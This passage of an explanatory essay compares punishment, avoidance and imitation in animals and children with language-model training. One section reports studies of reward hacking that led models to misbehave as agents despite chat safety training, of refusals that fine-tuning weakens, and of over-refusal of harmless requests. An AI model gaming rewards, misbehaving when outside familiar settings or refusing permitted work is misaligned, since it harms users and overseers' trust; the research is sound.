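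With a single weight for each box, the model cannot explain why only one of the two acts in Bouton and Schepers' experiment returned in each place, because both boxes would have the same weight. Similar experiments on fear led Paskewitz and colleagues to add weights for combinations of a cue and a place. They also note that less fear returns when extinction happens where the animal first learned it. If punishment works the same way, teaching a dog not to steal food in the kitchen should work better in the kitchen than at a training school.

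### After the shocks stop

Punished behaviour can also recover without any change of place. The American psychologist William Estes showed this in experiments published in 1944, which *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967) describes and reinterprets. Rats first learned to press a lever for food. Estes then stopped the food and, for the first 40 minutes, shocked some of the rats for pressing. Over the next four days, with neither food nor shocks, pressing declined steadily in the unpunished rats but rose again in the punished ones. Punished rats with one hour of earlier food training caught up with the unpunished rats, and those with five hours overtook them for a time.

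Estes concluded that the shocks had made the surroundings frightening and that pressing returned as the fear faded. If the shocks had only sped up extinction, the punished rats should have kept pressing less and less. To test the fear explanation, he put some punished rats back in the box for two hours with the lever removed, so that they could lose their fear without pressing. When the lever came back, these rats recovered much faster than rats that had stayed out of the box.

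Estes also found that shocks unrelated to pressing had similar effects, whereas such shocks had little lasting effect in Bouton's laboratory. The difference may come from the length of training, because fear dominates early in punishment and learning about the act itself comes later (see the section on animals and people). Estes punished his rats for 10 or 40 minutes in these experiments, while Bouton's laboratory used four half-hour sessions.

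*Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) recounts a different explanation, which Nathan Azrin and William Holz offered in 1966. Estes's rats got shocks only while there was no food, so a shock may have signalled that pressing would earn nothing. When the shocks stopped, the rats no longer had that signal. An earlier experiment by Holz and Azrin supports this possibility. It found that shocks during extinction could make animals respond for longer if they had previously received shocks together with food. But this cannot explain all renewal, because the punished rats in Bouton's laboratory could still earn food in the box where they got shocks.

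Azrin and Holz also described how suppression can come to depend on a warning signal. If a light is on whenever an act brings shocks and off whenever it doesn't, the animal soon learns to avoid the act only while the light is on. Some drivers similarly learn to slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it.

It is less clear how quickly a punished act returns once it earns rewards again. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues write that punished acts often return rapidly after punishment ends. But when Bouton's laboratory restored the food and removed the shocks, punished rats took about as long to resume pressing as they had taken to learn it. Rats that had gone through extinction resumed much faster. The researchers suggest that the punished rats had learned to hold back while food was available, so its return changed little for them, whereas for the other rats it brought back the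 conditions of the original training.

As noted earlier, severe punishers can stop an act permanently. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) reviewed experiments with shocks from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, in which stronger shocks produced more lasting suppression. Bouton's laboratory used 0.5 milliamperes, near the lower end of this range.

How long the effects of punishment last also depends on what else the animal can do. Solomon noted that most experiments in which the effects were temporary gave the animal no other way to get food, so it had to risk the shock or go hungry. When John Whiting and O. H. Mowrer punished rats for taking one route to food and then opened a second, safe route, the rats did not go back to the first. Even mild punishment can have lasting effects when the animal has a safe alternative. A teacher who also demonstrates the right act may therefore make a prohibition last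 longer.

### The dogs that kept jumping

Avoidance learning can last far longer than the effects of most punishment. In experiments published in 1953, Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne put dogs in a box with a barrier across the middle. A signal came ten seconds before a severe shock, and a dog could avoid the shock by jumping over the barrier in that time. Many dogs did this reliably after 5 to 15 trials. Solomon, Wynne and Leon Kamin then switched off the shocks but kept giving the signal. The dogs kept jumping throughout 200 further trials, often so quickly that bodily signs of fear had no time to appear.

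Avoidance differs from punishment largely in what the animal can find out. A hungry rat has a reason to try the lever again, and a single press can show that the shocks have stopped. A dog that always jumps in time never finds out what happens if it stays, and it is safe on the other side whether or not the shocks have stopped. Severe punishment can create the same problem, since a rat that never touches the lever can't learn that pressing has become safe. That may be why behaviour suppressed by the strongest shocks in Solomon's review did not recover.

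Solomon, Kamin and Wynne tried to stop the jumping by blocking it with a glass barrier, so that the dogs had to stay and discover that nothing happened. They also tried shocking dogs for jumping. Each method alone failed with most dogs, but the combination usually worked. Punishing the jump alone can even strengthen it, because the dog originally learned to jump in response to shock. Solomon reports a related experiment by J. Merrill Carlsmith, in which rats learned to run to avoid either a shock or a loud horn. When punished for running, they stopped sooner if the punishment was the one they had not been trained with.

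Some avoidance fades quickly, though. According to Solomon, the acts that take longest to learn as avoidance also disappear soonest. Dogs needed about 200 to 600 trials to learn to lift a paw to avoid a shock, and rats with a similar task never succeeded more than 30% of the time. Solomon suggests that lifting a paw is too close to a reflex, whereas animals can more easily learn to run or jump on purpose.

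Extinguished avoidance can return in a new setting, just as extinguished pressing for food can. Campese, Brannigan and LeDoux (2021) found this in rodents in *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, and *Renewal of Instrumental Avoidance in Humans* reports it in people. In these experiments, subjects first learned to expect something unpleasant and then learned that the situation was harmless, and the first lesson returned. The order of the lessons may therefore matter more than whether they involve reward or punishment.

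### Whether rewarded behaviour travels better

Early experiments suggested that the tendency to approach a reward transfers to new places better than the tendency to avoid punishment. Neal Miller and his colleagues taught rats to run down an alley to food, then gave them shocks there until they stopped. In a similar alley, the rats started running again.

Solomon thought the comparison was unfair because the rats had practised running the whole alley for food but had not practised any comparable response to the shock, which usually came near the food. He proposed leaving the shock on until the rat had run all the way back to the start. He thought running away would then transfer about as well as running towards food.

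More recent work shows that some rewarded behaviour is also tied to its setting. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, distinguishes actions, which an animal performs because it wants the result, from habits, which it performs regardless of the result. To tell them apart, experimenters take a rat that has learned to press a lever for food, give it the food separately and then make it ill, so that it no longer wants the food. Pressing was an action if the rat now presses less, and a habit if it presses as much as before.

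Bouton and Michael Steinfeld trained rats to press a lever for food, briefly in box A, where pressing became a goal-directed action, and for much longer in box B, where it became a habit. When the rats no longer wanted the food, they pressed less in box A but kept pressing in box B. In another experiment, pressing was also goal-directed in a third box where the rats had never been trained. So the action carried over to new places but the habit did not, although the rats had learned both with food.

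Bouton argues that what an animal learns first about an act transfers well to new settings, while what it learns second is more closely tied to the place where it learned it. Extinction, punishment and habit normally come second. Most punishment experiments begin by rewarding the act, so it is hard to tell whether rewards produce more durable behaviour than punishments do. A fair test would have to teach the prohibition before the animal had ever gained anything from the act.

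### Safety training as a second lesson

Language models usually learn in the same order as the rats. Pretraining on huge amounts of text first teaches a model to continue almost any kind of document, including harmful ones. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests.

An experiment at Anthropic comes closest to renewal. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had then begun to misbehave in other ways. After safety training on ordinary chat conversations, a model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. The programming tasks correspond to box A and the chats to box B. More varied safety training helped, as one would expect if the effect of the first training had been tied to the chat setting. More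 generally, people can often get around a model's refusals in situations that its safety training covered poorly.

Researchers can also look inside a model for the surviving ability. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make a version of GPT-2 produce less toxic text. The training hardly changed the components that promoted toxic words, but it made small changes elsewhere that kept the model from activating them. This is more direct evidence of suppression without erasure than a rat's lever presses can provide, although it comes from a small, old model.

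Refusals can also be thin in that they depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after safety training, one token at a time. On harmful requests, the probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of the answer and much less after that. The researchers then gave a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training the opening words of a refusal, such as "I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. So even a model without safety training usually completes a refusal once given its opening, and safety training can achieve a great deal just by changing how answers begin.

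This only loosely resembles renewal, because a position in an answer is not a setting in Bouton's sense. But the finding shows how a lesson can change behaviour a great deal while changing little of what produces it. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the refusal came later in the answer, its safeguards became harder to defeat.

Later training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from under 1% to about 16%. This differs from renewal. A rat that presses again in box A still holds back when it returns to box B, so its second lesson is intact. The fine-tuned model complied in the same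 setting where it used to refuse, which means that the new training had damaged the second lesson. In the later paper, Qi and colleagues found that limiting how far fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of the model's answers preserved more of the refusals.

A rat's punished lever pressing may recover during a week in its home cage, but time alone does not change a stored model.

Attempts to make models forget, called unlearning, more closely resemble the case of the rats that quickly resumed pressing after extinction. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. They chose facts that gave no clue to one another, so retraining on some could not teach the model the rest. Yet accuracy on the rest returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so most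 of that knowledge must still have been in the model.

A model can keep an unwanted ability even after it learns to imitate a model that never had it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model to give the same outputs as one that had never seen the unwanted material, and a little retraining brought the old ability back. The ability returned much more slowly when they started with an untrained model and taught it to imitate one that had gone through unlearning, because the new model copied the behaviour but had no older ability to recover.

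Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, far more than models that had learned the material and then received safeguards. The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

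## How avoidance hides mistakes and spreads caution too widely

Solomon's dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped, because they never stayed to find out that they were safe. Their fear was justified at first, but a learner can also start avoiding something that was good all along, after some bad luck or a false rumour, and never discover the mistake. Someone who wrongly believes that a restaurant is bad will stay away and go on believing it, whereas a meal there would correct the opposite mistake.

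### Dropping a good option

Suppose an option pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so it earns 0.2 per try on average. The learner keeps a running total and drops the option for good once the total falls below zero. Let $q$ be the chance that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 the learner loses on the first try and drops the option. With probability 0.6 it wins, and the total must then fall by a point twice, each time with chance $q$. So

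$$q = 0.4 + 0.6\,q^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3 (0.4/0.6). The smaller one applies, because a total that tends to rise may never fall below its starting point. The learner therefore has a two-thirds chance of dropping this good option, and about a one-half chance of dropping it within three tries.

The learner always drops the option with the reverse odds, a 0.4 probability of winning and a 0.6 probability of losing, after five tries on average. A learner that meets 100 options of each kind will eventually reject all the bad ones and about 67 of the good ones, so about 40% of the options it rejects are good.

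If the learner waits until its total reaches −5 before abandoning an option, its chance of abandoning the good one falls to $(2/3)^5$, or 13%. But it then loses five points on each bad option instead of one.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on one, hot or cold. The paper used the effect to offer a different explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. The learner would always keep an option that pays exactly 0.2 every time, because its total would never fall below zero. It would drop the risky option two times in three, even though that option has the same average payoff. An observer might conclude that the learner dislikes risk, although nothing in its rule penalises risk.

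This can happen even if the learner doesn't give up completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) extended the argument to learners that choose an option less often when they think it is worse. They still collect less evidence about the options they underrate than about those they overrate.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes an impatient learner. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports that the hot stove effect with a single uncertain option has been surprisingly hard to produce in the lab. This may be because people know that one bad result proves little. The effect is easier to find when people face many similar things and must work out which ones to avoid.

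### The bean planet

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had 88 students play a game called BeanFest. The beans ranged from round to oblong and had between one and ten speckles. Some kinds gave a player 10 units of energy and others took away 10. No simple rule such as "more speckles are better" separated the good beans from the bad, so players had to learn which combinations of shape and speckles were good. They saw 36 beans three times each and chose each time whether to eat. They found out what a bean did only if they ate it.

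Afterwards the students classified beans as good or bad without feedback, and got 77% of the bad beans right but only 61% of the good ones. Fazio and colleagues describe this as better learning about bad beans, but it also means that the students called about 58% of the familiar beans bad when half were. We would expect this error if students tended to correct the mistaken belief that a bean was good but not the mistaken belief that it was bad.

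A second experiment tested this explanation directly, with 208 students playing a version of the game for points. Half of them also saw what each bean they refused would have done. This extra information did not make them more accurate overall, but it divided their mistakes evenly between good and bad beans. If bad results simply attracted more attention than good ones, the mistakes should have stayed uneven. It made no difference whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding losses.

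In the last experiment, 75 students read a note, supposedly from an earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. The note recommended the beans to some students and warned others against them, and each version was true for some students and false for others. Students who had read a false recommendation tried the beans, lost energy and soon stopped. By the fourth encounter, they avoided the beans as often as students who had read a correct warning. But students who had read a false warning ate the beans less often from the start, and this hardly changed over 15 encounters. At the end they were far less accurate about these beans than any other group.

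A false warning therefore lasted much longer than a false recommendation, although both came from the same kind of source and concerned the same beans. This difference depended on the players believing the note. In an earlier version with a milder tip, only about half of them seemed to believe it, and the difference appeared only in that half.

### Rules that protect themselves

Even without bad luck or false warnings, a learner can fall into the same error if it draws too simple a rule from accurate experience. Rich and Gureckis showed this with 101 people who played a beekeeper collecting honey. The cartoon bees came in 16 varieties, which differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. Visiting a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and visiting a dangerous one cost 10. Only the four varieties with a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous.

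Suppose a player gets stung by a spotted bee with antennae and decides to avoid spotted bees. This rule prevents every further sting, but it also makes the player avoid the four harmless varieties that have spots and no antennae. The player then earns 16 cents for each round of 16 bees, when 24 were available, and sees no sign of the missing 8.

After 64 learning visits, players who saw results only when they visited a hive chose correctly on 71.5% of test trials, compared with 81.5% for players who also saw what the hives they avoided contained. The first group's choices were closer to a one-feature rule, so they were not just guessing more. They also overestimated the danger, judging that 36% of hives held dangerous bees, while the other group estimated 28% and the true figure was 25%. The group with full information did not earn significantly more money, though, partly because a few of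 its members kept visiting almost every hive.

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a learning trap as a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. In their experiments, about 20% of players found the correct two-feature rule, while about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. The trap persisted through several changes meant to prevent it. FORRT's public record of replications lists a repetition of the first experiment with an effect about three quarters as large as the original.

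A simulation in the 2015 paper helps to explain the cause. A model that learned to ignore features that seemed irrelevant, and got feedback only when it approached, permanently avoided some harmless cases. It did not do this when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen cases, so the problem came from which cases it stopped getting feedback on. The problem also disappeared when the researchers switched off the model's ability to ignore features, though it then learned more slowly what to avoid. An employer that rejects every applicant without a degree has a similar problem, because it never sees how well those applicants would have worked.

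A demonstration can free a trapped learner, but often doesn't. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), some players who had settled on a one-feature rule watched the choices, but not the earnings, of a computer-controlled partner. When the partner followed the best rule, about a third of the 25 trapped players found it too, while none of the 19 trapped players who continued alone did. When the partner followed the other one-feature rule, more than 90% stayed trapped, even though this partner visited the hives they were wrongly avoiding. They may have thought the partner incompetent, or failed to work out its rule.

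*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) describes five later experiments, which again found that seeing the best rule demonstrated helped, but that most trapped learners stayed trapped. A demonstration gives learners evidence they missed through avoidance, but they still have to understand what they are seeing.

Children are less prone to this problem than adults. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) gave preschoolers, young schoolchildren and adults a task with a learning trap. The children explored more and learned the task's true structure better, although exploring more can lead to more losses along the way.

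### How far a bad experience spreads

Missing feedback explains only part of the caution in BeanFest. Students also classified beans they had never seen, and called about 62% of them bad. Their errors about familiar beans explained some of this tendency, but it remained after Fazio and colleagues allowed for those errors. It also remained among players who had seen the effect of every bean in the game and knew the good and bad ones equally well. People tended to call a new bean bad when it lay exactly halfway between a good and a bad one.

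A neural network that played the same game helps separate the two effects. Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003), in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, trained it to tell good beans from bad. With feedback on every bean, it made no mistakes. With feedback only on the beans it "ate", it recognised nearly all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones. It also classified new beans as bad too often, but its errors about familiar beans accounted for this, which was not the case for people. People therefore seem to add a prior of their own, giving more weight to resemblance to something bad than to something good.

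Experiments with sounds point to a similar difference. In 2010, Schechtman, Laufer and Paz taught people to associate one tone with a gain and another with a loss, then played new tones close to each. People treated new tones as the loss tone more often than as the gain tone. They might have heard that a tone was new and responded cautiously, or they might no longer have been able to tell it from the original.

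Resnik, Sobel and Paz (2011), in *Auditory aversive learning increases discrimination thresholds*, measured how small a difference between two tones people could hear. Before training, people could tell tones apart if they differed by about 2.6% around 1,000 Hz, or 26 Hz. They needed a larger difference after a tone had been paired with something unpleasant. After a pleasant outcome, or after just hearing the tone, they needed a smaller one, as is usual with practice. Resnik and Paz (2015), in *Fear generalization in the primate amygdala*, found a similar pattern in monkeys, which distinguished tones less finely after an unpleasant smell than after a pleasant one.

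If this is right, punishment can leave a learner unable to hear the difference between two sounds. That is worse than learning too wide a rule, because the learner has to learn to hear the difference before they can narrow the rule.

The evidence is mixed, however. A 2018 attempt to replicate the 2010 experiment found *wider* generalization from the tone paired with gain, but its participants had not learned the two tones equally well, so the result may be weak evidence either way. *Perceptual learning is robust to manipulations of valence and arousal* (2022) found that emotional valence had no reliable effect on how children or adults learned to make fine distinctions. Reward can also produce extremely wide generalization, as it did in Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons that had earned food at a single tone.

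Amitay, Moore and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback Valence Affects Auditory Perceptual Learning Independently of Feedback Probability*, asked listeners to pick the odd one out of three identical tones. The feedback was random, but listeners whose feedback suggested that they were doing badly distinguished tones better afterwards. This is compatible with the work on unpleasant tones. Listeners who are told that their answers are poor have a reason to listen harder, whereas someone who hears a tone paired with a bad smell has a reason to react quickly to anything like it. A teacher who wants students to make fine distinctions should probably criticise their judgments and avoid making the material unpleasant.

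### Refusing harmless requests

Language models also spread caution too widely when they refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, a fault known as over-refusal. Paul Röttger and colleagues measured it in 2023 with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. One of the harmless requests asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a computer program. The harmful requests are necessary because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

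The largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless requests outright and partly refused another 22% when given Meta's recommended standing instructions, which emphasized safety. Without those instructions, outright refusals fell by more than half, so the caution came partly from the instructions and partly from training.

OR-Bench, a later and much larger test that Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, has 80,000 harmless requests written by language models. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. On a harder selection of about 1,000 harmless requests, Claude 3 Opus refused around nine in ten, while GPT-4o refused fewer than one in ten. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 refused well under 1% of the harmless requests in its own evaluation. The models had improved, but Anthropic's figure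 is not comparable with the OR-Bench results, because the harder OR-Bench selection favours requests that strong models had already refused.

Both punishment and demonstrations can cause over-refusal. Penalising an answer shifts probability to others the model already favours, which often include refusals after safety training. Demonstrations had this effect in a 2023 study by Federico Bianchi and colleagues. They fine-tuned models, without penalties, on ordinary instructions mixed with examples of safe answers to harmful requests. A few hundred of these examples made the models much safer, but with too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that looked unsafe. The training data showed when to refuse but included too little to show when refusal was unnecessary.

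The most direct remedy is to supply the missing cases. Meta included harmless requests close to the boundary, with helpful answers, in Llama 3's training data. The WildJailbreak training set, released in 2024, combines harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form. The harmless requests are near misses in Winston's sense, since a request to kill a process shares most of its wording with a request to kill a neighbour but is harmless.

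If a developer penalises harmful answers and never tests harmless requests, a model that refuses everything has a perfect record. Paired harmless examples make its unnecessary refusals count as errors, just as the extra feedback revealed the bean players' mistakes.

Another approach, which OpenAI described in 2025, trains the model on whether its *answer* is safe, instead of training it to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. A model trained this way can explain the general chemistry of fireworks and leave out a recipe. This is most useful when the same question could come from a student or from someone planning harm, because no amount of training would let the model always tell from the request who is asking.

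### When wide caution pays

Refusing something harmless is a mistake in hindsight, but a policy that produces such mistakes may still be sensible. Let $p$ be the probability that the thing is harmful, $G$ the gain from approaching it if it is harmless, and $L$ the loss if it is harmful. Approaching earns $(1-p)G - pL$ on average, and avoiding earns nothing. So the learner should avoid it when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

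When the possible loss equals the possible gain, a learner should avoid anything with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. When the loss is 99 times the gain, that threshold falls to 1%, and a learner that follows it will mostly be avoiding harmless things. A rat that avoids every flavour resembling one that made it ill may miss a few meals, but eating something poisonous could kill it.

This can't fully explain the caution in BeanFest. In one experiment, Fazio and colleagues made the stakes unequal:

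| Good bean / bad bean | Avoid if chance of harm exceeds | Beans approached during the game | New beans called bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 / −2 | 83% | 73% | 57% |
| +2 / −10 | 17% | 63% | 61% |

Players approached more beans when the possible gains outweighed the possible losses. But even when a bad bean lost them only 2 points and a good one earned them 10, they called most new beans bad. In the test they only had to say whether each bean was good or bad, so they gained nothing by erring towards "bad". People may bring this habit from everyday life, where harms are often larger than the benefits they forgo by being cautious.

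The formula also covers only a single encounter. If the learner will meet the same thing $n$ times and one try settles whether it is harmful, trying it is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,n\,G > p\,L$$

In the beekeeping game, an unfamiliar bee is dangerous with probability 0.25. If it appears only once, a visit loses a cent on average, so the player should stay away. If it appears twice, trying it once is profitable on average, and over the four appearances in the game the average gain is 3.5 cents. Caution that suits a traveller passing through can therefore be a mistake for someone who lives there.

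A language model receives the same kinds of request repeatedly, and its developer can have people label examples without letting the model give any harmful answers. The developer can therefore learn, at almost no risk, that questions about Python processes are harmless. Refusing them is a mistake under any plausible estimate of the stakes.

Labels help less when the harm depends on who is asking. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a certain chemistry question intends harm. If the damage from helping that person is 100 times the benefit of an ordinary answer, the model should answer. If the damage is a million times the benefit, the model should refuse, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 people it turns away meant no harm.

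## What imitation teaches and where it misleads

A learner who avoids something gets no more firsthand evidence about it, but can still watch someone else try it. A demonstration can also convey much more at once than a reward or a punishment. Suppose a task has five steps with ten possible acts at each, which makes 100,000 sequences. A learner who is rewarded only for completing the correct sequence, and never tries the same one twice, needs about 50,000 attempts on average. If a trainer rewards every correct step, the learner needs an average of 5.5 tries per step, or about 28 in all. A learner who can remember and copy what it sees may need to watch only once.

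### Dogs that copy their owners

In *Social learning in dog training*, Fugazza and Miklósi (2015) compared two ways of teaching dogs new acts. Twenty dogs had already learned to imitate their owners on the command "Do it!". The other 18 belonged to professional trainers who used shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that comes closer to the wanted act. Each owner had half an hour to get five correct performances in a row. Owners who succeeded in their second session then had ten minutes to teach the dog a word for the act. The researchers tested the dogs on the word a day later.

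| | Copying | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a sliding door five times in a row | 19 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Jumped in the air five times in a row | 14 of 20 | 7 of 18 |
| Obeyed the word in the same place | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 |
| Obeyed the word in a different place | 11 of 14 | 1 of 11 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant, though the dogs that succeeded by copying were also faster at both acts. Most of the shaped dogs remembered the word where they had learned it, but only one obeyed it elsewhere. These dogs learned the word after the act, so this may be another case in which the second lesson depends on the setting where it was learned. Fugazza and Miklósi suggest that watching the owner gave the other dogs a memory of the act that depended less on the place.

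The half hour excludes the time the copying dogs had already spent learning to imitate on command, so copying looks quicker than it would be for a dog without that training. The researchers also recruited owners according to the training method the owners already used, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Both groups got food, so the experiment compares demonstrations plus rewards with rewards alone.

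Jumping was hard to teach by either method. Fugazza and Miklósi suggest that owners may have discouraged their dogs from jumping up at people, in which case an old prohibition interfered with the new lesson. Fugazza (2014) points out that dogs cannot copy many human acts, and recommends imitation to supplement other training methods.

### Copying steps that do nothing

A dog can copy its owner opening a door without knowing why the door opens, but if it doesn't know which steps matter, it may copy useless ones too. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching*, tested this kind of copying with 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four. A person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. Half of the chimpanzees and half of the children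 started with an opaque box, and the rest started with a transparent one that let them see the barrier. The table gives the median share of the participants' own pokes that went into the top hole.

| | Opaque box, then clear box | Clear box, then opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 59%, then 6% | 0%, then 8% |
| Children | 71%, then 80% | 75%, then 80% |

The chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step once they could see that it did nothing, but the children kept it, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room. Psychologists call this copying of useless steps over-imitation.

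In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to train children not to copy useless steps. They praised three- to five-year-olds for spotting such steps, for example tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children then watched the experimenter perform a useless step while taking a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object. When they tried to get the turtle out alone, they performed the useless step far more often than children who had not watched him. Those who had been best at spotting useless steps copied as often as the rest. Many children copied the step even after the experimenter had announced that the study was over and asked them to check quickly whether the turtles were back in place.

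In another experiment, an experimenter warned 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. The warning did not significantly reduce copying, but it did not name the useless step, so the children still had to work out which one he meant.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate acts as causes. In their test, an adult performed a useless step on one half of an object and retrieved a toy turtle from the other half. Children copied the step when a connector joined the halves. When a gap separated them, children performed the step no more often than they would have without a demonstration. If children copied only to please the experimenter, they should have copied the step in both cases.

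Confusion about causes cannot fully explain why children copy useless steps. *'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues) reviews 54 studies and describes children who copied useless steps that came after the reward was out of the box. In one experiment, two adults opened a box in front of a child, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the child copied the method of the adult who stayed. In another, children dropped the useless steps once they thought the experiment was over, unlike in the work of Lyons and colleagues. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with simple, familiar objects. Copying increased with age, and children who copied a step were more likely to call it silly.

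Copying useless steps can still be a sensible response to what the adult seems to intend. An adult who performs a step three times without saying "oops" probably has a reason for it. The step may also be part of a custom the child is learning, such as clinking glasses before drinking. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, found that children took into account which steps had worked in earlier demonstrations, and that they copied whole sequences more often from a teacher than from someone who did not seem to know how the toy worked. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, children also copy useless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

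Copying an extra step also usually takes little time. If the step takes one second and leaving out a necessary one wastes twenty, copying saves time on average whenever the step has more than a 5% chance of being necessary. This may be why adults copy unnecessary steps too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, zoo visitors who did not know they were in an experiment watched a stranger open a transparent box once and walk away. Most of the children and most of the adults copied the stranger's useless steps, although the stranger had not tried to teach them.

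Children's habit of copying useless steps is easier to prevent than to correct. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which children who first saw only the necessary step performed none of the useless ones. When a second adult then demonstrated the useless steps, these children performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

### What children stop looking for

A demonstration can also mislead by leaving things out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed image of the child's face. For some children, an adult said she would show them how the toy worked and then made it squeak. For others, she either broke off after the squeak to do something else, made the toy squeak as if by accident, or demonstrated nothing. The adult then left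 the children to play for as long as they liked.

| | Seconds spent playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Lesson interrupted | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Squeak by accident | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Taught children explored less and found less. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that this is a rational inference about a helpful teacher. In their model, a teacher tends to choose the demonstration $d$ that makes the child most confident of the true hypothesis $h$, and the child takes this into account:

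$$P_{\text{child}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P_{\text{child}}(h), \qquad P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{child}}(h \mid d)$$

Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to only squeak or to both squeak and light up. An accidental squeak gives her no evidence about the light, so she should still think each equally likely. A teacher whose toy does both can show only the squeak, which leaves the child 50% sure of the truth, or show both functions, which makes her certain. If the teacher chooses each demonstration in proportion to how sure it would make the child of the truth, the teacher shows only the squeak one time in three. If the toy only squeaks, the teacher always shows only the squeak. A child who is taught only the squeak should therefore be 75% sure that the toy does nothing else. If she also assumes that the teacher expects her to reason this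 way, she should be 83% sure.

The model also predicts that the inference depends on whom the adult is teaching. In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing a lesson meant for another child, but not after one meant for an adult, who might need to be shown different things.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated part of this work with 148 Hungarian preschoolers. Taught children again tried fewer kinds of action (4.4) than children who saw an interrupted demonstration (6.2). They also found fewer of the other functions, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a new condition, children discovered a function themselves before the adult said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" They tried 5.8 kinds of action, so the adult's words did not narrow exploration much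 by themselves. However, the researchers replaced ten children who would not or could not discover a function, so those who remained in the discovery groups may have been keener explorers.

### How a copier's mistakes add up

Engineers also train robots and self-driving cars by imitation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict what an expert did in each situation the expert met. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with text. But good drivers rarely get close to a ditch, so their examples seldom show how to steer away from one. A car that makes a small error may end up in a situation missing from its training data, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

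Let $e$ be the chance of a mistake at each step and $T$ the number of steps. If the copier loses one point per mistake and recovers at once, it loses $eT$ points on average. With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, that is 1 point.

Now suppose the copier never recovers, so it loses a point at the step where it first goes wrong and at every step afterwards. A mistake at the first step costs $T$ points, one at the second step costs $T-1$, and so on, so the average loss is at most

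$$e\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

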